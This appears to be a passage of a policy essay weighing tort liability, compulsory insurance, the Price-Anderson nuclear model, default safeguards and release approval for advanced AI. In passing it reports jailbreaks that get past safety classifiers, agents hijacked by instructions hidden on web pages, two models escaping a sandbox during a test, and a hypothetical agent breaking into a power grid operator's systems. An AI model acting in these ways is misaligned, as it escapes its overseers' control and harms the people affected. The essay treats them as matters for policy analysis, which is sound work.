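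For AI, the gap could be much wider. Suppose a developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A developer worth $50 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected payment is only $50 million a year, or 5% of the expected loss. A safeguard that removed the danger for $200 million a year would save society five times its cost, but the developer would lose money by adopting it. If victims had only a 50% chance of winning in court, the expected payment would fall to $25 million a year.

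Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks a $20 billion bill is extremely unlikely to bankrupt any of the largest developers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, considers other problems more serious at these companies, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, which keeps them from worrying about paying for a disaster they are sure won't happen.

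Even these companies might be unable to pay the damages from a $1 trillion disaster. Their stock-market values exceed that amount, but those values depend on the profits investors expect, which would collapse if a company's model caused the disaster.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes making companies pay before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident reveals that a company was running such a risk, a court would award punitive damages on top of compensation.

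Suppose a business asks an AI agent to lower its electricity bill, and the agent breaks into a grid operator's computers and causes a local blackout that does $10 million in damage. Ordinary liability would charge the developer $10 million. Under Weil's proposal, the court would also ask how likely the same failure was to cause a national disaster, and charge the developer for that risk.

In the earlier example, the expected loss was $1 billion a year and the developer's expected payment was $50 million, so these damages would have to make up the other $950 million a year on average. If the chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit is 10% a year, the damages have to be $950 million / 0.1 = $9.5 billion, which the developer can pay. If the chance is only 1%, they have to be $95 billion, and the developer is judgment-proof again. With these numbers, the proposal works fully only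 if near misses that lead to successful lawsuits are at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe.

The court also has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If the jury put the chance at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the damages would fall from $9.5 billion to $950 million. This estimate is a risk evaluation, but it can come years after the release because the court needs it only for the trial. The developer, however, has to guess at release what a jury will later conclude.

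Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that current American law greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In the blackout example, the punitive damages are 950 times the compensation. Trout's earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), raises the same constitutional objection. It adds that suitable near misses may be hard to find and that companies would learn very little from such damages about which precautions to take.

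Weil also concedes that companies might work hard to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent catastrophes. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This is a sensible limit, but applying it takes technical knowledge that a court may not have.

Many claims could fail on causation before a court considers damages. Someone who makes a pathogen might use a textbook, a search engine and two AI models. The victims would have to prove that one model made a difference, and its developer might hold the only record of what the model produced for the attacker. Courts also sometimes decide that a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. This argument becomes harder for a developer to make as the kind of misuse becomes better known.

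Open-weight models make both problems worse. The developer has no record of how people use their copies, and a user may have removed the safeguards or retrained the model. Strict liability could still make the original developer pay for harm from any copy. That would discourage dangerous releases, but also many harmless ones, because the developer could not limit how many people used the model.

Weil's proposal for punitive damages is strongest where ordinary liability fails completely. If a disaster killed everyone or left no working courts, no one could sue the company, so the threat of a lawsuit can't deter it from taking that risk. Courts could award punitive damages earlier, after a smaller accident, but some catastrophes may come without one.

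Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulators take over. He is right that liability addresses the basic problem of developers imposing risks on others without paying for them. But his proposal depends on frequent near misses, successful lawsuits and a large change in constitutional law, which makes it a risky centrepiece. Liability makes more sense as an addition to minimum safeguards.

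### Making companies carry insurance

Governments often deal with judgment-proof drivers by requiring insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected payment is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

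Insurance can also make people more careful if the insurer can observe care and charge careful customers less. If it can't, everyone pays the same premium and the insurer pays for the accidents, so customers have less reason to be careful than if they were uninsured. Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement may then work better. An AI insurer can observe some kinds of care, such as limits on who can copy a model's weights, and could use the audits that process laws require. But if evaluation lags, it can't tell whether a new training method made the model less dangerous, so it has no good basis for charging the developer less for using it.

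The insurance market is also too small for the largest risks. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. If the $50 billion developer bought that much, it and its insurers could pay at most $70 billion, or 7% of the $1 trillion loss, compared with 5% without insurance.

Weil supports compulsory insurance too. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of his February talk, he wants the required amount to rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, so the rule would depend on evaluating those capabilities. A legislature could base the amount on training compute or revenue instead, but both are imperfect proxies, so the amount would sometimes be wrong.

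### How nuclear operators share the cost

The United States covers nuclear accidents through compulsory insurance and a pooled fund. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers had little experience of reactors. The act makes reactor owners responsible for all damage to the public, removes most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, and limits how much they have to pay.

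The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage for nuclear accidents. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. Together the two layers provide about $15.5 billion, which a 5% surcharge can raise to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor. Congress decides what to do about any damage above the limit.

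No accident has yet needed the second layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the insurers' total payments for the 1979 Three Mile Island accident at about $71 million. Insurers were already offering money to nearby families when the governor recommended that pregnant women and young children leave the area.

Critics call the limit a subsidy, because the public or the victims bear any loss above it. The Congressional Research Service mentions the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The liability limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that the act guarantees victims money they might otherwise receive late or not at all.

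The critics are right in principle, but the size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. Suppose an accident at one reactor would cost $90 billion, about $74 billion of it above the liability limit. If the yearly chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000, the limit is worth about $740,000 a year to the owner. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it is worth about $74 million a year. Without a reliable estimate of that chance, nobody can say whether the subsidy is small or large.

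In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophes, nobody else could be sued for them, and the law would cap the developers' liability. One objection is that a cap makes companies careless. Trout points out that a company's assets limit its liability anyway. This is a good answer for a company whose assets are worth less than the cap, but a richer company would have less reason to be careful than it has now.

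The second layer is attractive when evaluation lags because nobody has to price the risk in advance; owners share the cost after an accident. But the nuclear fund is large because it has 95 contributors. Six AI developers paying $158 million each would raise less than $1 billion, and they would have to pay $2.5 billion each to match the nuclear fund. Sharing liability would also give them a stronger reason to monitor one another's safety, though competitors may not want to share the information this requires.

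### When nobody can price the risk

Insurers ordinarily have to set a price before any harm occurs. If an insurer can't estimate a risk because it hasn't been evaluated, it can protect itself by charging a very high premium, capping what it will pay, or excluding the risk from the policy.

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might cover up to several hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout, and that insurers might not offer cover much above $500 million. For comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports an average premium of about $1.5 million for a nuclear site's $500 million of cover, or 0.3%.

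AI losses are also likely to hit many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will hardly ever see more than twenty. But if all the businesses use the same AI model and the losses come from a fault in it, there is a 1% chance each year that the insurer will owe $10 billion. *The coverage gap* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company but worries about a failure that affects thousands of policyholders together.

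Trout replies that insurers can still use rough information to charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale or in riskier industries, and to refuse to cover those that lack basic protections, as they already do in cyber insurance. A developer can't learn from crude prices which precautions to take, but they may discourage it from deploying models too quickly and too widely. The argument is persuasive, but an insurer that works this way is a private regulator using the same proxies and procedures as a public one.

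The details of a compulsory scheme therefore matter a great deal. Trout expects little from a law that requires many companies to buy about $100 million of general AI cover. Insurers would exclude catastrophes and compete on price, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout prefers a law that requires the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, with no exclusions for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. It would also ban developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

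Governments can also insure risks that no company will. Under Trout's proposal, a government insurer of last resort would charge developers a premium that reflected the danger they posed, but this depends on someone being able to calculate that premium. If the government charged too little, taxpayers would be subsidising the risk.

Unpredictable liability can also hurt harmless businesses. Ball (2025) recalls in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that in the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits left vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get any. If fear of lawsuits raises insurance prices for everyone, liability is less precisely targeted at harmful businesses than it seems.

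### Exclusions and specialist policies

Insurers spent 2025 and 2026 working out how much AI risk to keep. Before then, most policies did not mention AI, so a general policy might unintentionally cover an AI accident. In 2025 AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from standard business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion immediately.

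Verisk, whose forms most American business insurers use, followed with standard AI exclusions in January 2026. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that the broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when generative AI causes them. Insurers can choose whether to add the exclusions, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) advises businesses that many traditional policies still cover AI losses. By November, exclusions were spreading and most customers had not checked their policies, according to Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026).

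These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Developers cannot buy the cover they want. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes specialist policies with limits far below the leading developers' potential liabilities. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover exists.

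Specialist insurers often test an AI system in simulations before they cover it, to see how often it makes mistakes. This can work well for a customer-service chatbot, which handles thousands of similar requests and makes errors often enough to count. Such testing is much less useful for estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe, and it depends on the kind of evaluation that may come too late.

Other conditions of coverage may not carry over from cyber insurance. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. The figure accompanies an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to insurers, so it deserves some caution. Conditions can also backfire. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover a company's executives over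 a safety problem that staff had reported internally. Executives would then have a reason to discourage such reports.

The insurance industry disagrees about excluding AI risks from cover. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in 2026 that exclusions would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh represents buyers, so it has an interest in broad cover, but victims share that interest. When a policy excludes a harm, the business is still liable but has to pay by itself, which a small business may be unable to do.

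### What the law provides now

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove that a careless company's AI had harmed them. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after failing to get agreement. The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not victims prove that the manufacturer was careless.

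Victims still have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, or its link to the harm, once the victim shows that it is likely, though the company can rebut the presumption. Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A permanent lag in risk evaluation makes this defence much more useful, so it could bring back the problem that strict liability was meant to solve. Countries may restrict the defence under certain conditions. The directive covers only harm to individuals, and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

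The United States mostly relies on ordinary state law for AI liability. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute causation. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would instead protect developers who publish enough information about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their tools.

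The best-known cases concern chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy to proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Another family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of a 16-year-old. The solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking more than $110 million from Google, whose AI search summary falsely stated that the company faced a lawsuit from a state attorney general. All three cases involve known victims and text from a single system. Victims of a pathogen or a large cyberattack would find it much harder to prove what caused the harm.

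### The four test cases

The developer of the large harmless model does better under liability than under any of the earlier designs, because it owes nothing. Compulsory insurance would remove some of this advantage. An insurer that judged risk by size would charge the developer a high premium, and the developer could not prove in time that the model's risk was lower.

Liability law also covers the small dangerous model, without officials having to adjust a threshold to include it. But the team behind it probably has little money, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it. A government could require the team to carry insurance only if it knew the team existed, and the insurer might exclude biological harm anyway. Shavell suggests extending liability to those with some control over a judgment-proof party. For AI, this could be an investor or the cloud company that rented the team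 its computers, who would then have a reason to ask what the team was building.

If outsiders build a scaffold that makes a released model stronger, and someone then misuses the model, a court could hold the original developer, the scaffold's author or the person who misused it liable. A developer that could not have foreseen the scaffold would probably not be liable under a negligence standard, but might be under strict liability. Insurance has an advantage over compute thresholds here because policies usually last a year. The insurer can ask about new scaffolds at each renewal and change the price, whereas a new scaffold would not change the model's status under a compute threshold.

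A developer can be liable if a model it uses only internally escapes or attacks someone outside the company. But the model's near misses may hurt nobody outside, in which case no victim could sue and no court could award the punitive damages Weil proposes. The revised EU directive doesn't help either, because it applies to products put on the market or into service.

### Judging a company after the harm

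Unlike the earlier designs, courts give the people who were harmed a direct say. A victim can bring a claim without persuading a regulator that it matters, and the company can answer the evidence, receive reasons for the decision, and appeal. Making a company pay for harm it caused is also much easier to justify than burdening one because its model is large.

Ball observes that nearly all tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts rarely establish the facts or set a precedent. The Character.AI settlement may have been a good result for the families, but it left other developers without a final ruling on what the law requires of them.

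Negligence also gives companies poor notice. A developer learns what counted as reasonable care only when a court decides, perhaps years after the release. Judges who know how badly things turned out may also think the danger was more obvious than it was. Strict liability is fairer in this respect, because the company knows from the start that it must pay for the harm it causes. Punitive damages for a catastrophe that never happened are the hardest to defend. Two juries could look at similar near misses and reach figures billions of dollars apart, with no later event to show which was right.

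A court is also a poor place to decide how much risk the public should accept. The Cato Institute points out that judges see only the information the two sides present. Those sides are the company and the people it has already hurt. Other people the next model could harm are not represented, and if the harm is large enough, compensation will come too late for them.

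## Safeguards required of every advanced model

If compensation would come too late, a government can require protections before a model does any harm. A default safeguard is a protection that every model in a broad class must have, whether or not anyone has shown it is dangerous. Every new car has seat belts, for example, because nobody knows which cars will crash. Similarly, the technology-based standards for air pollution required plants to install good controls before EPA had measured the risk.

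Lawmakers still have to define which models count as advanced, probably by training compute or company spending, and those proxies will misclassify some models. But every model that meets the definition must have some safeguards, even if its test results are late or wrong.

### Protecting a model's weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's controls. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in 2024 that a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 kinds of attack and five levels of security. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, explains that level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 deals with more advanced criminal groups and disloyal insiders, and level 5 is for companies that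 state hackers have made their priority.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a package of more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. One control requires two people to authorise access to the model weights. The company also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. At a gigabyte a second, a thief would need about 17 minutes to copy a terabyte of weights. A limit of a megabyte a second would stretch that to more than eleven days, leaving time for someone to notice.

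Companies can't easily show how much theft such measures prevent, because outsiders can't inspect their networks. *ChatGPT Agent*, a 2025 post by the blog AI Lab Watch, calls any claim to have met OpenAI's "High" security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". An auditor could at least check whether the controls exist.

Securing a model costs far more when the attacker is more capable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims for a standard that could plausibly stop the world's most capable state hackers, and stresses that it has to leave AI researchers productive. Even if the weights were perfectly protected, competitors could still distil the model by using its answers, or learn how its developer built it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation is enough to pass on some of that knowledge.

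### Identity checks and filtered answers

A developer that hosts its own model can block dangerous answers for most users and make exceptions for users it has vetted. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with classifiers, separate language models that monitor each conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's refusals.

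Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers reduced the success rate of their artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and use about 24% more computing power. Anthropic later reported that outside testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which it said it could fix.

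Biologists sometimes need the blocked information, so Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifiers. It first checks that the organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed the usage rules. OpenAI does something similar for hacking. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reserves the most advanced cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers, plans to give defenders wider access later, and refuses more requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

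There is much less evidence about the identity checks than about the filters. A criminal could steal a trusted customer's account, or work for the customer. The filters have limits too, and a high refusal rate is less reassuring than it looks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and OpenAI has other safeguards that might catch a persistent attacker.

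### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can remove dangerous material, such as papers on enhancing viruses, from a model's training data. They have to do this before there is a model to test, so it makes little sense to wait for evaluation results.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on filtering training data, from several models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats without making them worse at unrelated tasks. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biological text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool. These models were small by current standards, and a larger one might infer more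 of the missing information. Filtering also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers want.

Filtering suits biology better than hacking. Much of the knowledge needed to break into a computer is ordinary programming knowledge, and a developer can't remove that from a model that is supposed to write software.

### Tools, logs and staged release

An AI agent can do less damage if its access is limited. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a programming agent that runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. By default, the agent has no internet access and can change files only in the current project. Blocking internet access also protects the user, because instructions hidden on websites can't hijack the agent.

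OpenAI originally gave the cloud version of its agent no internet access. Users objected, partly because the agent often needed to download missing software, so OpenAI now lets them choose which sites it can visit. Companies tend to loosen such defaults when customers find them inconvenient. Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from one during a test. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* quotes the company as saying that it then tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity".

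Logs let a developer see what an agent has done and stop it. Since the summer, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says that testing after the July incident suggested its ordinary production safeguards would have prevented it. This is the company's own assessment, and those safeguards were not in use during the test where the incident happened. Logging takes storage and staff time, and it reduces customers' privacy somewhat.

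Pausing the work requires a way to shut the system down. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require certain developers to maintain this ability. An inspector could check it with a drill, without knowing the model's capabilities.

Staged release is already common for models that are good at hacking. Conger reports that OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic with Mythos, have each given such a model to a small group first. Individual cases show the benefit. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers before it released the model. It is harder to say how many attacks the extra time prevents. Staged release also makes organisations outside the chosen group wait for a tool that could help them defend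 themselves.

### Protections outside the model

Governments can also make dangerous uses of AI harder, whichever model someone uses. A person who designs a pathogen with AI still needs the DNA, and many laboratories order theirs from specialist companies. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains that companies like his screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If an order looks worrying, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it.

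Screening DNA orders costs money and delays some of them, so a company that skips it may win the business. Screening has been voluntary for most American suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a stronger policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. The policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, does not cover privately funded buyers.

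The policy may still influence other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects conditions on access to the American market to spread screening more effectively than diplomacy. Much work remains, and Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

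AI also makes screening harder, because it can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles the original. Wittmann and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) used AI to redesign dozens of toxins and related proteins on computers, and screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers upgraded it, the software caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening therefore needs maintenance and testing, but neither requires officials to know what each new AI model can do.

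Once a company fixes a software flaw and its customers install the update, no model can exploit that flaw on their computers. AI can find flaws quickly, so the bottleneck is increasingly the people who write, test and install the fixes. Governments could pay to maintain widely used free software and set deadlines for hospitals and power companies to install urgent updates. However, rushed updates sometimes break things, which is a serious problem for a hospital.

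### When a company cannot rule out danger

AI companies already go partway toward default safeguards by applying protections when they can't rule out that a model needs them, without waiting to be sure.

After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not established a need for them. It wanted to practise using them before they became necessary. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this. It explained that this takes longer to determine as a model approaches the threshold, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

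In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer for its user, as "High" in biological and chemical capability despite having no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. Fortune (2025) reports that the safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging some requests for expert review. OpenAI classified GPT-5 the same way. By February 2026 this precaution had become normal, and OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models".

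GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. It was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's "canary" tests, which the company regarded as necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

These decisions still depended on evaluation. Anthropic chose ASL-3 for Opus 4 partly because the model clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tasks, and it left Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker standard because its results were well below the threshold. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, too inconsistent for High. That model scored 87% on the consistency test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. Lowering the standard of proof moves the threshold, but small differences in test scores can still determine which safeguards a model gets.

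Companies also have a lot of discretion in classifying their models. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* observes that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not classified as High. NTI praised the agent's High classification as a good example of precaution, and it probably was. But if the test results were similar, a company could have used them to justify the opposite decision.

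On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical. The precaution was correct, and it brought the stricter controls forward by 25 days. But it began only after the tests, when Astra had already existed for some time.

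Anthropic's rule is much closer than OpenAI's to requiring safeguards by default, and the difference would matter if the tests came even later. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so without timely results every new model would get them. OpenAI applied its cyber safeguards only after a model passed the canary tests, so it would not apply them without results.

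### Who should have to prove it

A legislature could require safeguards on every advanced model unless its developer proves them unnecessary. One argument for this is that when nobody can get reliable evidence in time, the side that has to produce it loses, so putting the burden of proof on developers would keep the safeguards in place.

A draft bill from Anthropic puts the burden of proof on the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. If evaluation permanently lags, the department will rarely be able to prove this in time, and almost every model will be released. The draft would also make developers test their models and publish safety plans,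 but the department would still lose in court if it lacked evidence of the risk.

The argument also assumes that some advanced models are dangerous. Astra is good evidence of this for hacking. The evidence for biology is weaker, since companies have mostly said that they could not rule the danger out. A sceptic can fairly point out that we can't rule out much about any new technology, and that a rule based on this alone would cover everything.

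Requiring a safeguard of every advanced model also makes sense only if leaving a dangerous model unprotected is worse than protecting a harmless one. That depends on the safeguard. Keeping unnecessary logs does little harm, but an unnecessary ban on a model that helps doctors could lead to deaths.

Developers can best produce the proof because they have the model, the staff and the money. Putting the burden of proof on them also gives them a reason to pay for better tests. At present, a company that doesn't look for danger has fewer duties than one that looks and finds it. But even an honest developer may be unable to prove that its model is harmless, so it would have to rely mostly on facts about how it built the model, as under the EU's presumption.

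Finally, the safeguards have to work. The evidence that they do is reasonably good for classifiers and filtered training data, but much thinner for identity checks and weight security. I don't expect thin evidence to defeat the argument for cheap measures, but it matters a great deal for expensive ones.

### No release without approval

The strictest default is that nobody may release an advanced model until an official approves it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill along these lines in September 2026. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily halt work on certain advanced models, and create a federal department to inspect and approve others before deployment. *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* (The News International) adds that the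 department would license AI laboratories and set an "adaptable and rolling threshold" for which models count as advanced. The bill's prospects are uncertain because, although Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the majorities reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) are too small to override a presidential veto.

Under an approval rule, a developer can't release a model until its evaluation is finished, so a slow test causes a delay rather than a mistaken release. If the test takes two years, the model is two years out of date when it is approved for sale. If no test ever becomes reliable enough to show that a model is safe, an honest official can never approve one, and the rule becomes a ban. An official under political pressure might approve models anyway on weak evidence, and the rule would then offer the public very little protection.

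Some people would welcome the ban. They argue that if nobody can tell whether a model could cause a catastrophe, nobody should release it, just as a company may not sell a drug before proving it safe. A law would also bind every company in the country. Voluntary pauses are fragile because a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead.

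The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because a clinical trial normally ends with a result that most experts accept. A ban would also stop useful models, including those that find software flaws so that people can fix them, and it would not bind other countries. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes the alarm in Washington in July over Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, and notes that Chinese companies tend to publish their models' weights. An American ban would leave Americans exposed to such models with fewer tools for defence. Supporters can reply that the bill calls for international agreements, though these would take time and require verification.

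A ban may be right for some systems, but legislators should then vote for it and defend it. A ban that results from an approval procedure nobody can pass is harder to accept. Requiring approval makes the most sense for publishing the weights of the most capable models, because publication cannot be undone and the developer can still offer the model as a hosted service while it waits.

Officials who lack clear authority to stop a model's release may turn to a law written for something else. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to temporarily hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. If a law gave officials a narrow power to stop releases, their decisions would be easier to predict and to challenge.

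### Choosing how strong the safeguards should be

Default safeguards don't require anyone to evaluate a particular model, but deciding how strong they should be requires an assumption about how dangerous advanced models are. For example, nobody would pay to protect a model against state hackers if a thief could use it only to translate documents.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent half the harm from a dangerous model, while keeping the model off the market costs society $2 billion and would prevent all of it. The table gives the probability of danger above which each measure is worth its cost.

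| Harm if the model is dangerous | Chance that justifies the safeguards | Chance that justifies a ban instead of the safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 0.4% | about 40% |
| $1 trillion | 0.004% | about 0.4% |

People who disagree widely about the danger could still agree on the safeguards. They would be much less likely to agree on the ban, because its justification depends on a number that nobody can measure. The example also assumes that the safeguards prevent half the harm, which is a guess.

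Lawmakers can reduce this dependence by specifying the attacker instead of the model. For example, they could require security that keeps out a well-funded criminal group, and hire testers to try to break in. Goemans and colleagues describe a similar shift in evaluation, where developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time. Specifying the attacker makes the standard easier to test, but choosing criminals over state hackers still requires judging who would want the model and what they could do with it.

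### What legitimate users lose

Safeguards that block requests will block some innocent ones. An extra refusal rate of 0.38% means 3,800 mistaken refusals in every million ordinary requests, and perhaps none of the million came from an attacker. The mistakes also fall unevenly, since a biology classifier may block a virologist every day but will hardly ever affect someone asking for a recipe.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it wanted, and could interrupt defensive security work, long-running tasks, and even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Exempting trusted users is the natural solution, but Anthropic offers exemptions to organisations it already has a relationship with. A researcher at a small university in Kenya may be just as trustworthy as one at a large American company but have no way to prove it. A public body could accredit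 researchers on behalf of all developers and hear appeals from those it rejects.

Filtering training data causes a different loss, because an exemption can't restore knowledge the model never learned. A developer could train a separate model for approved laboratories, or let them supply the missing papers in their prompts. Both options have drawbacks, and the second works only because filtering is an imperfect safeguard.

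### Open weights and small developers

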